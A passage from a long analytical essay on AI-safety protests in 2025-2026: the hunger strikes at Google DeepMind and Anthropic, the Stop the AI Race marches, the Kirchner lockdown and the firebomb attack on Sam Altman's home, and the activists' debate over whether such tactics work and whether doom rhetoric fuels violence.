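Later events supported Samin's view that companies would need governments. In July 2026, by Axios's count, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules at the same time. In the table's terms, they wanted someone to detect cheating. Critics such as the economist Christian Catalini, quoted in The Next Web, raised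 a further difficulty: "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?"

That does not show that Trazzi asked for the wrong thing in 2025. The petition was also a conditional offer, since its signers said that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. Ten months earlier, Trazzi had tried to get the head of one company to say something similar.

### What Google DeepMind said

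Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Business Insider in the first days of the fast. It later gave the press a general statement about the benefits of AI and its commitment to safety, but would not say why Hassabis had not replied to the two men. The statement did not address the conditional pause.

A week before Trazzi arrived, Google had defended its safety testing in some detail after 60 parliamentarians complained about it. The parliamentarians had asked about things Google said it was already doing, but Trazzi and Sheremet wanted something new from the company. Answering them would also have shown other activists that hunger strikes get a response.

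Hassabis also may not have been free to make the promise. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which uses its models throughout Google's products, so a commitment to halt frontier development would have affected much more than one research laboratory. He could still have given his personal opinion, as he did at Davos in January 2026, when he said he was open to the idea.

According to Trazzi, people inside the company were friendlier. He wrote during the fast that employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony had expressed support in the street. He also reported talking with two sympathetic Google DeepMind employees and with David Silver, one of the company's best-known researchers, whom he described as vaguely sympathetic. One reader who had doubted the hunger strike viewed it more favorably after hearing this.

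These are Trazzi's accounts, and none of the employees has confirmed them publicly. Even if they are accurate, they don't show that he changed anyone's mind. A critic pointed out at the time that some people at Google DeepMind were already very worried about AI. They could sympathise with Trazzi without doing anything differently at work.

### The documentary

Trazzi and Samin had agreed to look back on the protest at the end of the year, and another reader of their exchange planned to remind them both on 20 December. On 8 January 2026, Trazzi released a 22-minute film about the fast on YouTube. In his announcement, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), he called the film the best follow-up he could offer Samin to explain why he had fasted and what the fast had achieved.

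Trazzi had raised part of the money on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. He originally budgeted $7,650 for editing and a script. According to his report to donors, the final cost was about $13,500, of which about $8,000 went to editing, $1,500 to scriptwriting and the rest to sound, voice-over and the thumbnail image. Manifund and a private donor together covered $4,500, so he presumably paid most of the cost himself.

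The film had 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time when he wrote the report. The cost was about 16 cents a view, which is cheap, but the average view lasted less than two minutes. The total watch time equals about 7,000 complete viewings. Most people who clicked on the film cannot have heard much of the case for a conditional pause, although they would have learned from the title that somebody had gone on hunger strike over AI.

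Trazzi was also pleased with the film's apparent influence at Google DeepMind. Comments from friends there led him to conclude that people inside the company were watching the film, and he believed it had helped bring about Hassabis's remark at Davos.

### The march to three companies

Trazzi next took the demand to the other frontier companies in San Francisco. On Saturday, 21 March 2026, his new group, Stop the AI Race, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters at noon, then marched to OpenAI in Mission Bay and on to Elon Musk's xAI in the Mission District. The group wanted Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk each to commit publicly to a conditional pause. It wrote on its event page that it had already made the same request to Hassabis and that he had "taken the first step" (Stop the AI Race, 2026).

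The organisers had tightened the wording since September. A chief executive would now commit to stop developing frontier models if every other laboratory in the world *credibly* did the same, with independent auditors checking compliance. The new wording addressed two of the weaknesses in the London letters by covering development as well as releases and requiring companies to halt, not just agree to halt. It also made the condition harder to satisfy, since nobody had yet set up a body of auditors with access to every major AI company, least of all those in China.

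Trazzi put attendance at nearly 200 in a post quoted in exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens of protesters outside Anthropic. "Dozens" could loosely describe nearly 200 people, and some may have joined along the way. Trazzi's claim that it was the biggest AI safety protest in American history is plausible, since earlier ones had been very small. The protest was smaller than PauseAI's march in London three weeks before.

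The organisers asked only for the conditional promise, although Futurism reported that the protesters wanted a complete stop to AI development. Some protesters may have wanted that, including Reichstadter, who was there. The organisers argued that the companies had already come close to making the promise. In a passage quoted by SFist (2026), they said that OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing if another laboratory was closer to AGI. That is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because it would leave the leading company free to finish building AGI, while a conditional pause would require the leader to stop too.

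In its preview of the march, SFist objected that the organisers had not explained what they wanted people to accomplish during a pause, and that every Chinese company would have to agree to it, which "seems impossible". The second objection extends Samin's to another country. Trazzi was more confident, telling Campbell that once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI." But he takes the hardest step for granted, because companies that privately want to race can all agree to a pause and then break it, and promises alone can't be enforced.

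The federal government was the obvious body to enforce a halt, but the White House had just released a legislative framework for AI, and President Trump was encouraging Congress to limit the companies' liability. A campaigner who followed Samin's advice in March 2026 and lobbied in Washington for a mandatory halt would have had little reason to expect one. Three chief executives who had all spoken about the dangers of AI were probably easier targets, though their promises would have been weaker than a law.

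None of the three is reported to have made the promise that day. Stop the AI Race marched again on 11 July with a coalition of 13 groups, this time from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google. Sloan estimated the crowd in the low hundreds.

In September 2026, Trazzi asked San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development within the city. He wrote in a notice to supporters that Amodei and Altman had both called for government intervention and that Washington had not answered them. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that only about two dozen people came to the group's rally outside the technology conference on 17 September. Unlike a promise from Hassabis, a pause ordered by the city could be enforced on the companies within its borders. But it could not bind Google DeepMind in London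 or any company in China, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to stop while their rivals continued. Trazzi had designed the conditional pause to avoid that outcome.

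## The alleged threat against OpenAI staff and the crisis in Stop AI

The hunger strikers risked only their own health, but in November 2025, two months after the London fasts ended, members of Stop AI began to fear that their co-founder Sam Kirchner might hurt someone else. He disappeared on 21 November, and OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay indoors because of a threat he had allegedly made. The following April, police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas on suspicion of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. Critics blamed both episodes on the blockaders' and hunger strikers' message that AI may soon kill everyone.

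### A quarrel over a demonstration

Most of what is known about Kirchner's last week in the group comes from Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, and Wynd Kaufmyn. Both spoke to The Atlantic, which could not reach Kirchner for comment.

Hall had joined Stop AI earlier that year, and its members elected him leader on 28 October, though Levy calls him the interim leader. On Sunday, 16 November, Kirchner fell out with the others at a planning meeting over the wording of messages for a demonstration, because he preferred gloomier language than Hall did. He left, saying he would carry out his idea alone. That evening, according to Hall, Kirchner demanded access to the group's money and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for a concussion. Hall showed the magazine his discharge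 form, which supports his account of the injury but doesn't establish who caused it.

Hall said Kirchner was apologetic but torn the next morning and told him, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Stop AI expelled Kirchner, kept him from accessing its funds and told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. By Hall and Kaufmyn's account, nothing came of that first call. The group then handled the matter privately and stayed in contact with him until Thursday evening.

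City Journal, a conservative magazine, reported that Kirchner had wanted the money to buy a weapon. Stop AI's more cautious statement, reproduced alongside a WIRED report, said that Hall feared Kirchner might get a weapon, but that the group did not believe he had one or could afford one. Hall had just been punched and may have suspected the worst, so his fear is not evidence that Kirchner planned to get a weapon.

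### The lockdown of 21 November

Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. When he missed a court hearing that day, members went to his apartment in West Oakland. The door was unlocked and his bicycle was gone, but he had left his laptop and phone behind. They contacted the police again and warned the security departments of the major AI companies.

Just before 11 a.m., police received an emergency call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay, WIRED reported. In a recording of police radio, a speaker named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. OpenAI sent its employees three pictures of him and a message that he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The company told them to take off their badges when leaving and to avoid clothes with its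 logo. Later, a senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity".

According to Goldman, callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". The Atlantic attributed a series of emergency calls to his fellow activists, but Stop AI later said it was "unaware of any specific threat". Perhaps one member had heard something the others had not, or a fear came to be described as a threat as the story passed from callers to police to OpenAI. The lockdown was a reasonable precaution either way, but it does not confirm what Kirchner said or intended. No account places him at an OpenAI office that day.

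In early December, San Francisco police were still warning that Kirchner could be armed and dangerous, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. His friends worried more about his safety than about any danger he posed. Briefly's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search* reports that Kaufmyn and Phoebe Thomas Sorgen guessed he was camping somewhere, and that Hall was looking for him. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026 and had not returned when Kaufmyn's trial opened. There is no sign that he tried to carry out any attack he may have planned.

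### Stop AI without its founders

In its public statement, Stop AI disavowed Kirchner's actions and said that it wished no harm on anyone, "including the people developing artificial superintelligence". The group asked him to let his friends know he was okay and told him he had not yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from. The statement ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win."

One reader thought this ending was badly misjudged, because hundreds of people had just spent a day wondering whether the group's co-founder would attack them. The reader also objected to the idea that Kirchner could come back, and said he should never work on AI issues again. But the appeal to Kirchner is easier to excuse than the slogan, because it had a practical purpose. If he was considering violence, it was worth telling him that he still had something to lose.

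PauseAI US quickly pointed out how strictly it runs its own protests. Its organisers turn away signs with blood or other images that might suggest violence, and they assign a volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear. The group also acknowledged holding a lawful protest with Kirchner outside OpenAI in February 2024, when he was campaigning under the name "No AGI".

Reichstadter had left Stop AI in August, so by late November the group had lost both men who led its blockades. This was a heavy loss for an organisation that once had about four full-time members and 15 part-time volunteers. Hall wanted a more hopeful message that didn't only frighten people. He also proposed a global general strike, to be held before AI replaced so many workers that a strike would no longer matter. By April 2026 the group had five co-leaders. One of them, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman that the group was still protesting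 at the headquarters of frontier companies.

### How a warning might lead to violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and long-standing critic of these groups, wrote the Techdirt article about Kirchner. She argued that talk of "imminent doom" can radicalise vulnerable people even if nobody calls for violence. City Journal made much the same case. Their argument has roughly five premises:

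1. Activists tell the public that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, and that particular people are knowingly causing this.
2. Some listeners believe it completely and fear for the people they love.
3. Someone who expects so great a harm will think extreme acts justified to prevent it.
4. Peaceful protest seems too slow to work in time.
5. Among the many people who believe all this, a few are angry, isolated or ill enough to act.

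The first premise fits Stop AI well. Its website said humanity had one to three years left, and at one of its protests a person dressed as an OpenAI robot pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head. Kirchner said he wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. In September 2024, Reichstadter wrote that if AGI developers were treated in proportion to the danger they posed, "many would have a bullet put through their head". Stop AI later claimed that it had "always adhered to nonviolent activism". That may be true of its protests, but Reichstadter's remark is hard to reconcile with a commitment to nonviolent language by the group's leaders.

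Friends' accounts of Kirchner also fit the second and fourth premises. He often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister, and Hall said Kirchner was exasperated by the movement's slow progress.

The third premise is more doubtful. Even an enormous harm can only justify an act that would help to prevent it. If someone killed the head of an AI company, the company would appoint another, its competitors would carry on, and the public would probably turn against the people who had warned about AI. John Sherman, a podcast host who had interviewed Kirchner, made this point when he publicly begged him not to hurt anyone, writing that violence "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". The same reasoning answers Dossier, a publication hostile to the AI safety community, which asks why anyone who sincerely expects extinction would stop at writing "strongly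 worded op-eds".

The blogger thezvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, explained that people worried about AI so often say violence won't work because nearly all of them already agree it is immoral, so only its futility needs explaining. Futility alone is a weak reason to reject violence, though, because political violence has sometimes succeeded. It did for the American revolutionaries, although they had an army and a lone attacker does not. Someone who rejects killing only because it fails might change his mind if he thought he had found an exception.

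The third premise may still describe how some people reason, even if they reason badly. Stop AI's legal strategy, the necessity defense, rested on a similar idea, though the group applied it only to nonviolent acts. That limit came from a separate commitment to nonviolence, which a member could abandon while keeping the group's other beliefs. If Hall's account is right, Kirchner abandoned it, at least for a few days.

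The fifth premise makes the argument hard to test. It predicts very few attackers among many listeners, so neither thousands of peaceful activists nor one violent man can show whether it is right. Apocalyptic beliefs also inspired violence long before the current fear of AI. Tech Policy Press gives the example of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. He had no protest movement to radicalise him, but he justified nearly 20 years of bombings by the need to destroy modern technology before it led to disaster.

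### What peaceful groups can do about it

PauseAI replied that people frightened about the future will look for some way to act, and that organised groups give them a peaceful one. It argued in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that without such groups there would still be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", but nobody urging restraint. Sizemore similarly thought Stop AI's work mattered more after the attack, because it would "give people something other than violence to do".

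Kirchner already had plenty to do. He had organised blockades, faced arrest for them and was due in court, but by Hall's account he gave up on nonviolence anyway. His case is better evidence that a group can spot danger early. Other members knew him well enough to notice the change, refused him money and reported him to the police within a day or so of the alleged assault. Even City Journal credited Stop AI with raising the alarm. Nobody knows whether he intended an attack, so nobody can say whether the group prevented one. However, an adviser to the organisers later wrote that he felt responsible for missing the possibility that Kirchner could act out to this extent.

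Another reply is that a warning is still true even if an unstable person might hear it. An engineer who finds that a dam is about to burst should warn the people living below it, even if one of them might attack the dam's owner. If AI could cause human extinction, keeping quiet to prevent a few crimes would be a terrible trade. thezvi defended speaking the truth as one sees it, but conceded that a few people who worry about AI were "at least flirting with the line".

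This is a good defence of warning people, but it doesn't cover everything activists have said. Saying that OpenAI is attempting to murder everyone goes beyond warning that AI may kill everyone, because it makes a claim about the company's intentions, for which the technical arguments provide no evidence. The accusation is also more dangerous than the warning, because most people believe that force is permissible against a murderer. Activists could drop it without weakening their case. They could also stop saying the world has one to three years left when they don't know how long it has, since a short deadline makes peaceful methods look hopeless.

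### The firebomb at Altman's home

The attack in April 2026 left much better evidence than Kirchner's disappearance. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) swore that Daniel Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to San Francisco and threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt.

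He was also carrying a document in three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed what appeared to be the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He added that since he was going to encourage others to kill, he "must lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter urging Altman to redeem himself if he survived. Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a version of the document to people at his former college that day.

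If he wrote and meant this, he had followed the critics' argument almost step by step, from extinction to personal blame to killing. He also seems to have lost patience. In December 2025 he had posted on PauseAI's Discord server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

Villalobos did not connect him to any group. Her affidavit included only what she needed to justify an arrest, so it doesn't rule out a connection, but the groups' own accounts also suggest that his ties to them were slight. According to PauseAI, he joined its public server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He held no role in the organisation and attended none of its events. Stop AI said that he had joined its online forum some months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking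 about violence get me banned?" He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

Both groups offered Moreno-Gama a peaceful outlet, and he made little use of either. Their rules kept him from promoting violence on their sites, but after he fell silent, Stop AI had no way to tell what he was thinking. Kirchner's colleagues could judge his mood in person, which moderators of an open forum can rarely do, and one odd question is little to report to the police. Moreno-Gama was more open in an online exchange with the hosts of a podcast about AI. KRDO reported that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare.

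Prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama in state and federal court. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The federal charge over the attempted fire carries five to 20 years in prison. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the district's U.S. attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

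One of his lawyers, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in May, when Ward said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. By July the defence was attributing his actions to acute psychosis. His diagnosis could make him eligible for diversion, which in California allows some defendants to receive treatment instead of standing trial, but his lawyers were not seeking it at that stage. A judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

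Psychosis would not disprove the argument about radicalisation, which is largely about vulnerable people, but it would make the role of activists' warnings much harder to judge. Fear of extinction may have driven him to violence, or he may have been so ill that another fear would have done so if he had never heard of superintelligence. Not every attacker with a grievance against AI seems to be motivated by fear of extinction. A few days earlier, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers".

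### Who should lower their voice

PauseAI condemned the attack and banned Moreno-Gama from its server. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group usually does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Stop AI also condemned the violence and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. The Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

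OpenAI thanked the police and said that there was "no place in our democracy for violence against anyone", whichever side of the debate they were on. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

On his blog that day, Altman called public fear of AI "justified" but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". The Verge reported that he also suggested a critical New Yorker article had put him in more danger, a claim he later walked back.

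Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* found Altman's appeal hollow. In 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If people who warn of extinction share the blame when a listener turns violent, so do the heads of AI companies, who have reached far more people than Stop AI has and whom the public has more reason to believe. Altman did not call anyone a murderer, though, so activists can fairly make this argument only about the warning of extinction.

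Platformer also argued that people are less likely to turn to violence if they believe they can control AI companies through votes and laws. It noted that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, the California safety bill, and for a weaker AI Act in the European Union. This lobbying doesn't make OpenAI responsible for a firebomb, but critics say that the belief that peaceful methods are hopeless helps lead people to violence. Companies and legislators can do more than protesters to show that this belief is false.

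Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about new machinery. He recommended engaging with groups that oppose AI, and thought it wrong to blame violence on their mere existence. Weiss-Blatt was unpersuaded, telling Goldman that the lockdown at OpenAI had been a warning sign and asking how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility for what followed.

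## The dispute among AI safety advocates over hunger strikes

Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, shared the strikers' fears but wrote some of the most detailed criticism of the 2025 hunger strikes. He thinks AI is 70 to 85 percent likely to kill everyone, and he wants governments to be able to prevent anyone from building superhuman AI until people know how to do it safely. While Reichstadter, Trazzi and Sheremet were fasting that September, he wrote online that he respected their courage but wished they had not started, because the strikes would not work. Trazzi replied from London, and a long argument followed among people who mostly agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do.

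### Samin's case against the fasts

Samin did not object to hunger strikes in general. He thought they could be very powerful under certain conditions, of which three mattered most:

1. The striker makes a just demand that the target could realistically grant.
2. The public already sees the cause as legitimate, so the striker's suffering wins sympathy and people put pressure on the target.
3. The target has the power to advance the cause by giving in, and looks like a villain if he refuses.

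He also wanted to see a wise strategy and a group of supporters. In his view the fasts failed on all three main conditions.

On the first, he thought no AI company would concede a political demand because a few outsiders had stopped eating. That is hard to dispute for Reichstadter's main demand, that Anthropic give up developing AI, but less fair to his request for an explanation from Amodei, which would have taken the company an afternoon. Trazzi told Samin that the criticism applied mostly to Reichstadter. Samin agreed, but separately objected that the conditional pause would never take effect.

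Elliot Callender's strike in 2026 was a better test of this condition. He offered to stop if Anthropic put a warning on its products, which TechSpot pointed out the company could do on its own, but he was still there on the tenth day. A demand that is easy to grant is evidently not enough. Samin would have expected this, since he thought a strike also needed public sympathy.

Samin thought the second condition was the main obstacle. Someone who has never heard that AI might cause human extinction learns from a hunger strike only that a stranger is very frightened of it. Samin wanted the public to learn that scientists take the danger seriously, and why, which a man with a chalkboard cannot easily convey. He added that the American media rarely give hunger strikes much coverage, and he expected any coverage of this one to make the strikers' views look more marginal.

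Samin objected that a fast does little to turn mild agreement into alarm. Polls in which most Americans favour regulating AI do not quite refute this, because a person can want regulation without thinking the situation is urgent enough for people to starve themselves over it. Samin can't have thought the public was hostile, since he also urged activists to mobilise the public support that already existed.

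The third condition started an argument about whether activists should portray company leaders as villains. Trazzi said he had never portrayed Hassabis that way. He considered his request reasonable given what Hassabis had said about AI safety. Samin replied that a hunger strike was then the wrong tactic, because it works by making the target look bad for refusing.

Another reader asked whether any protest avoids this, especially when the protesters are accusing someone of causing human extinction. Samin thought many do, since people can march against a decision without attacking the decision-maker's character, while a hunger striker shows the public a person suffering and tells them who could end it.

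One participant saw nothing wrong with calling the chief executives evil, arguing that they were pursuing profit and status and believing whatever was most comfortable, when they had a duty to check seriously whether their companies were building something that will kill everyone. The participant thought the charge fitted Amodei and Hassabis less well than most of the others. Samin answered that the public could not infer any of this from some people being on hunger strike. The participant then argued only that a chief executive looks unfeeling if people are going hungry outside and he does not even comment.

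Amodei and Hassabis stayed silent, so the strikers could at least complain about that. But a passerby who concludes from this that Amodei is cold still hasn't learned anything about superintelligence.

### Trazzi's reply and the case for trying

Samin called the fasts "vibe-protesting", meaning that the strikers felt powerless and did what seemed fitting without working out what it would achieve. He had talked to Reichstadter before the fast and was not convinced that Reichstadter had a theory of change, an account of how an action is supposed to achieve its goal. He thought Reichstadter was fasting because it felt like the right thing to do in an emergency.

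Reichstadter's words support that reading. When he ended his fast, he wrote that people "who have everything at stake" could not stand by, according to UnHerd. This is a statement about duty, and someone who fasts out of duty may not need a theory of change. But people deciding whether to join or fund such a protest will want to know what effect it is likely to have, so Samin's question remains open for them.

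Trazzi said the description did not fit him. He said he had thought a good deal about why the London fast would do more good than harm, and that he felt empowered by being able to say honestly what he thought Google DeepMind should do. He offered to explain his reasoning to Samin in person outside the office.

Samin had also told readers to think about their theory of change for "more than five minutes" before risking their lives. One reader found this unfair to Trazzi, who had posted some of his reasoning a few hours before he began his strike. Samin replied that he meant people who might copy the strikers. He still thought Trazzi's reasoning was superficial, because it consisted of fairly obvious reasons for protesting at Anthropic and not OpenAI.

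Trazzi appears to have written the sympathetic comment, posted under Reichstadter's statement, that predicted further strikes at other companies. If so, he fulfilled his own prediction within hours. The prediction still had some merit, since he said he would not have been outside Google DeepMind without Reichstadter's example, and Sheremet then joined him.

The hope that early action would draw in others was central to Trazzi's plan, and later events have supported this part of it best. Reichstadter joined the march Trazzi organised in March 2026, and Callender began his own fast that November. Nobody knows how many of the marchers would have come anyway, but the strikers themselves were clearly still willing to protest after their fasts.

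Drawing people in helps only if they then do something useful. One critic thought Trazzi's answer only shifted the problem to the new strikers. The critic argued that if they are unwilling to die, their fasts will be as weak as his, and if they are willing, he has led them into more danger than he accepted for himself. The march partly answers this objection, because most of the people Trazzi brought together in 2026 did not have to fast.

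A defender of the fasts argued that the cause needs researchers and policy specialists, who should keep working rather than fast, but that some worried people may have a comparative advantage in protest, meaning that they give up less by doing it than others would. The defender added that an unusual tactic may achieve most when few people are trying it, because later hunger strikers may not get the news coverage that the first one does. The defender also challenged the critics to name something better that these particular men should have been doing.

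If a fast is valuable because it is rare, each person who copies it makes the next one less valuable, which conflicts with the hope of drawing in more strikers. The novelty had apparently not worn off by November 2026, since several technology sites covered Callender in his first week. But he had started four days after Anthropic's stock market listing, when reporters were already interested in the company.

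Samin's suggestions for better activism were rather general. He wrote that activists should explain their arguments, point to predictions that had come true, and design their actions to attract favourable attention. They should also study how earlier movements grew and trained local leaders. He added that a group does not need to hold a hunger strike to find out what effect it would have.

Another participant was less confident that anyone knew what works. This person said that Occupy Wall Street, the Women's March and the No Kings demonstrations had not clearly worked, could think of no large recent protest that had, and asked for examples from the past ten years. The participant argued that most projects fail but help people find out what works, and that the fasts might at least prepare the movement to expect sacrifices and notice a better moment for one. Someone else pointed to reviews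 of more than 60 academic studies of protest.

### A fast by someone who will not die

Before Trazzi started his hunger strike, an acquaintance told him that the game theory did not work. The acquaintance argued that Google DeepMind should ignore Trazzi whether or not he was willing to die, and that his death would make the world worse because he could have contributed more by living. The acquaintance did not expect Trazzi to starve himself to death or to serious harm, and so considered his threat empty.

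The argument can be set out as a simple comparison. Suppose each day of the fast does the company harm *b* through bad publicity, and the striker will stop after *n* days. The company also sees a probability *p* that he will die, which would do it harm *D*. Granting the demand costs it *c*, including the cost of encouraging other people to try the same thing. A company that cares only about its own interests should give in if

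*bn* + *pD* > *c*.

When the striker is known to be unwilling to die, *p* is close to zero, so the second term is negligible but the first remains. He can't threaten the company with his death, but he can still threaten it with *n* days of embarrassment. Whether that threat is empty depends on how much publicity he gets and how much he asks for.

Callender seemed to understand his own strike in this way. He tried to make *n* large by warning Anthropic of bad press if he had to go past 40 days, and he made *c* fairly small by asking for a warning label. Trazzi's *c* was also small if Hassabis thought the promise would never take effect, but Trazzi's fast lasted only seven days.

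The acquaintance's claim that the company should ignore even a striker who would die is much stronger. It assumes that *c* is always larger, presumably because a company that gives in once will face more strikers. Taken literally, it implies that every target should ignore every hunger strike, but Samin, who opposed these fasts, believed that some hunger strikes succeed. They succeed when the public is on the striker's side, which makes both *b* and *D* large. So the argument about empty threats mostly depends on Samin's second condition.

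Some defenders denied that the fasts were threats at all. One said that hunger strikes are meant for publicity and symbolism, not to win an immediate concession. The acquaintance partly agreed. Sheremet's plan to fast for one to three weeks was plainly not a threat to starve to death, he said, and nobody seemed to expect Trazzi to die, so Trazzi would not lose credibility by stopping. A critic replied that strikers who did not mean their protest to be extreme had misnamed it. This objection seems right, though limited, because most people take "hunger strike" to mean a promise to continue until the demand is met, and a fast with a planned end could be announced that way.

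Hunger strikes can harm people who do not intend to die. Trazzi had told Samin that the strikes so far were relatively safe, but that he was happy to be proved wrong. Trazzi ended his own fast on medical advice after seven days. Reichstadter took vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days, and one reader saw such precautions as a sign that the men were not seriously risking their lives. Samin warned that supplements, and even sugar, do not prevent death if a fast lasts long enough. He was also unsure what Reichstadter intended to do if Anthropic never gave in.

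Samin said that hunger strikers often get out of this position when their supporters publicly beg them to stop, for some plausible reason. The striker can then agree without appearing to surrender. Samin thought a strike needed a group of supporters, and this was one use for them.

### Whether attention is a good measure

Even the acquaintance who thought Trazzi's threat was empty conceded that the fast had "kinda worked" at getting publicity. Several defenders thought publicity was enough. They wanted extinction from AI to enter the Overton window, the range of ideas people consider reasonable to discuss in politics, and thought a policy such as a pause could not pass until it did.

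One of them proposed that activists use simple tests instead of an elaborate plan. They would ask whether the protest is getting attention, whether that attention is generally positive, and whether anyone is lying or breaking the law. Public opinion is hard to predict, so an activist who follows these tests may do as well as one who tries to calculate every consequence. The same reader thought even "not totally hostile" attention was probably worth having.

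Samin thought attention was a very bad goal, because people also pay attention to "luddites, lunatics, and crackpots". He thought the safety movement's advantage over such people was that its arguments hold up when checked, and that using a tactic a crackpot could use equally well gives up that advantage.

Both sides wanted favourable attention, but they disagreed about whether the hunger strikes were attracting it and how to tell. The articles and interviews that Trazzi cited to Samin show that reporters were interested, but not what their readers concluded.

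Later evidence partly supports Samin. Viewers of Samuel Shadrach's fast on YouTube commented more on his health than on AI, and the average view of Trazzi's documentary lasted under two minutes. Both fasts attracted people, and most of them learned little about the argument. However, articles about the strikers usually reported why they were fasting, often with Amodei's estimate of the danger, so readers who got that far had heard the point Samin wanted people to hear.

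The acquaintance raised another harm, which counting articles would not measure. The public forms its idea of a movement mainly from the members it notices, and hunger strikers are easier to notice than researchers. A few conspicuous protests could therefore make the whole movement look like Stop AI, even if nearly everyone in it were doing something else. The acquaintance disliked that prospect, though someone who thought the researchers had been too quiet might welcome it.

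On the second day of the London fast, which already had some coverage, one enthusiastic reader wrote that if it went viral, it would do more to reduce the risk of extinction than most safety researchers do in their careers. That could be true if the typical researcher reduces the risk very little. But the estimate covers only the best case and leaves out the possibility that a viral story could do harm.

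### "Delusional self-harm"

Reichstadter's statement got a harsher response from one reader on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The reader had no good rule for telling a legitimate hunger strike from "delusional self-harm" but thought this one was closer to the latter.

The reader reasoned that a hunger strike can either coerce its target or get the public's attention by showing how much the striker will endure. The reader thought coercion was clearly not going to happen here, and public attention was very unlikely because AI safety was not about to become a major public issue. Most of those who noticed would already agree with Reichstadter. The reader also suspected an unspoken motive of proving one's loyalty to other radicals. With such small benefits, the reader thought the harm to Reichstadter and any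 imitators should decide the matter. The reader downvoted the statement, reported it to the moderators and argued that the forum should not make such behaviour visible.

The forecast about public interest now looks wrong. By September 2026, Axios was reporting that the debate over extinction had spread well beyond the people who used to have it. No evidence shows that the hunger strikes caused this, but the issue became prominent within a year, so protesting about it was probably less hopeless than the reader believed.

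A second participant, who had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests, put the chance that such protests work at about 90 percent. This person was undecided about hunger strikes, which differ enough from marches that the evidence might not apply, but argued that if effective altruists tend to be too pessimistic about ordinary protests, they should be slower to dismiss an unusual one. The comment soon had seven votes of agreement and none against, which led its writer to suspect that the typical reader was less pessimistic than the people who posted.

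Another person replied that they did not support Reichstadter's protest because they did not think extinction from AI was a serious problem at the moment. They still wanted people who did see a serious danger to protest without waiting for the media's permission, and pointed out that the civil rights movement had started small and that its members had risked their health.

One participant tried to distinguish hunger strikes from other protests, arguing that hunger strikes work well when the target has a duty of care towards the striker, as at the American prison at Guantanamo Bay. Jailers control whether a prisoner eats and are answerable if he dies, so they have to respond. Anthropic had no such responsibility for a man on the pavement who was free to go home and eat.

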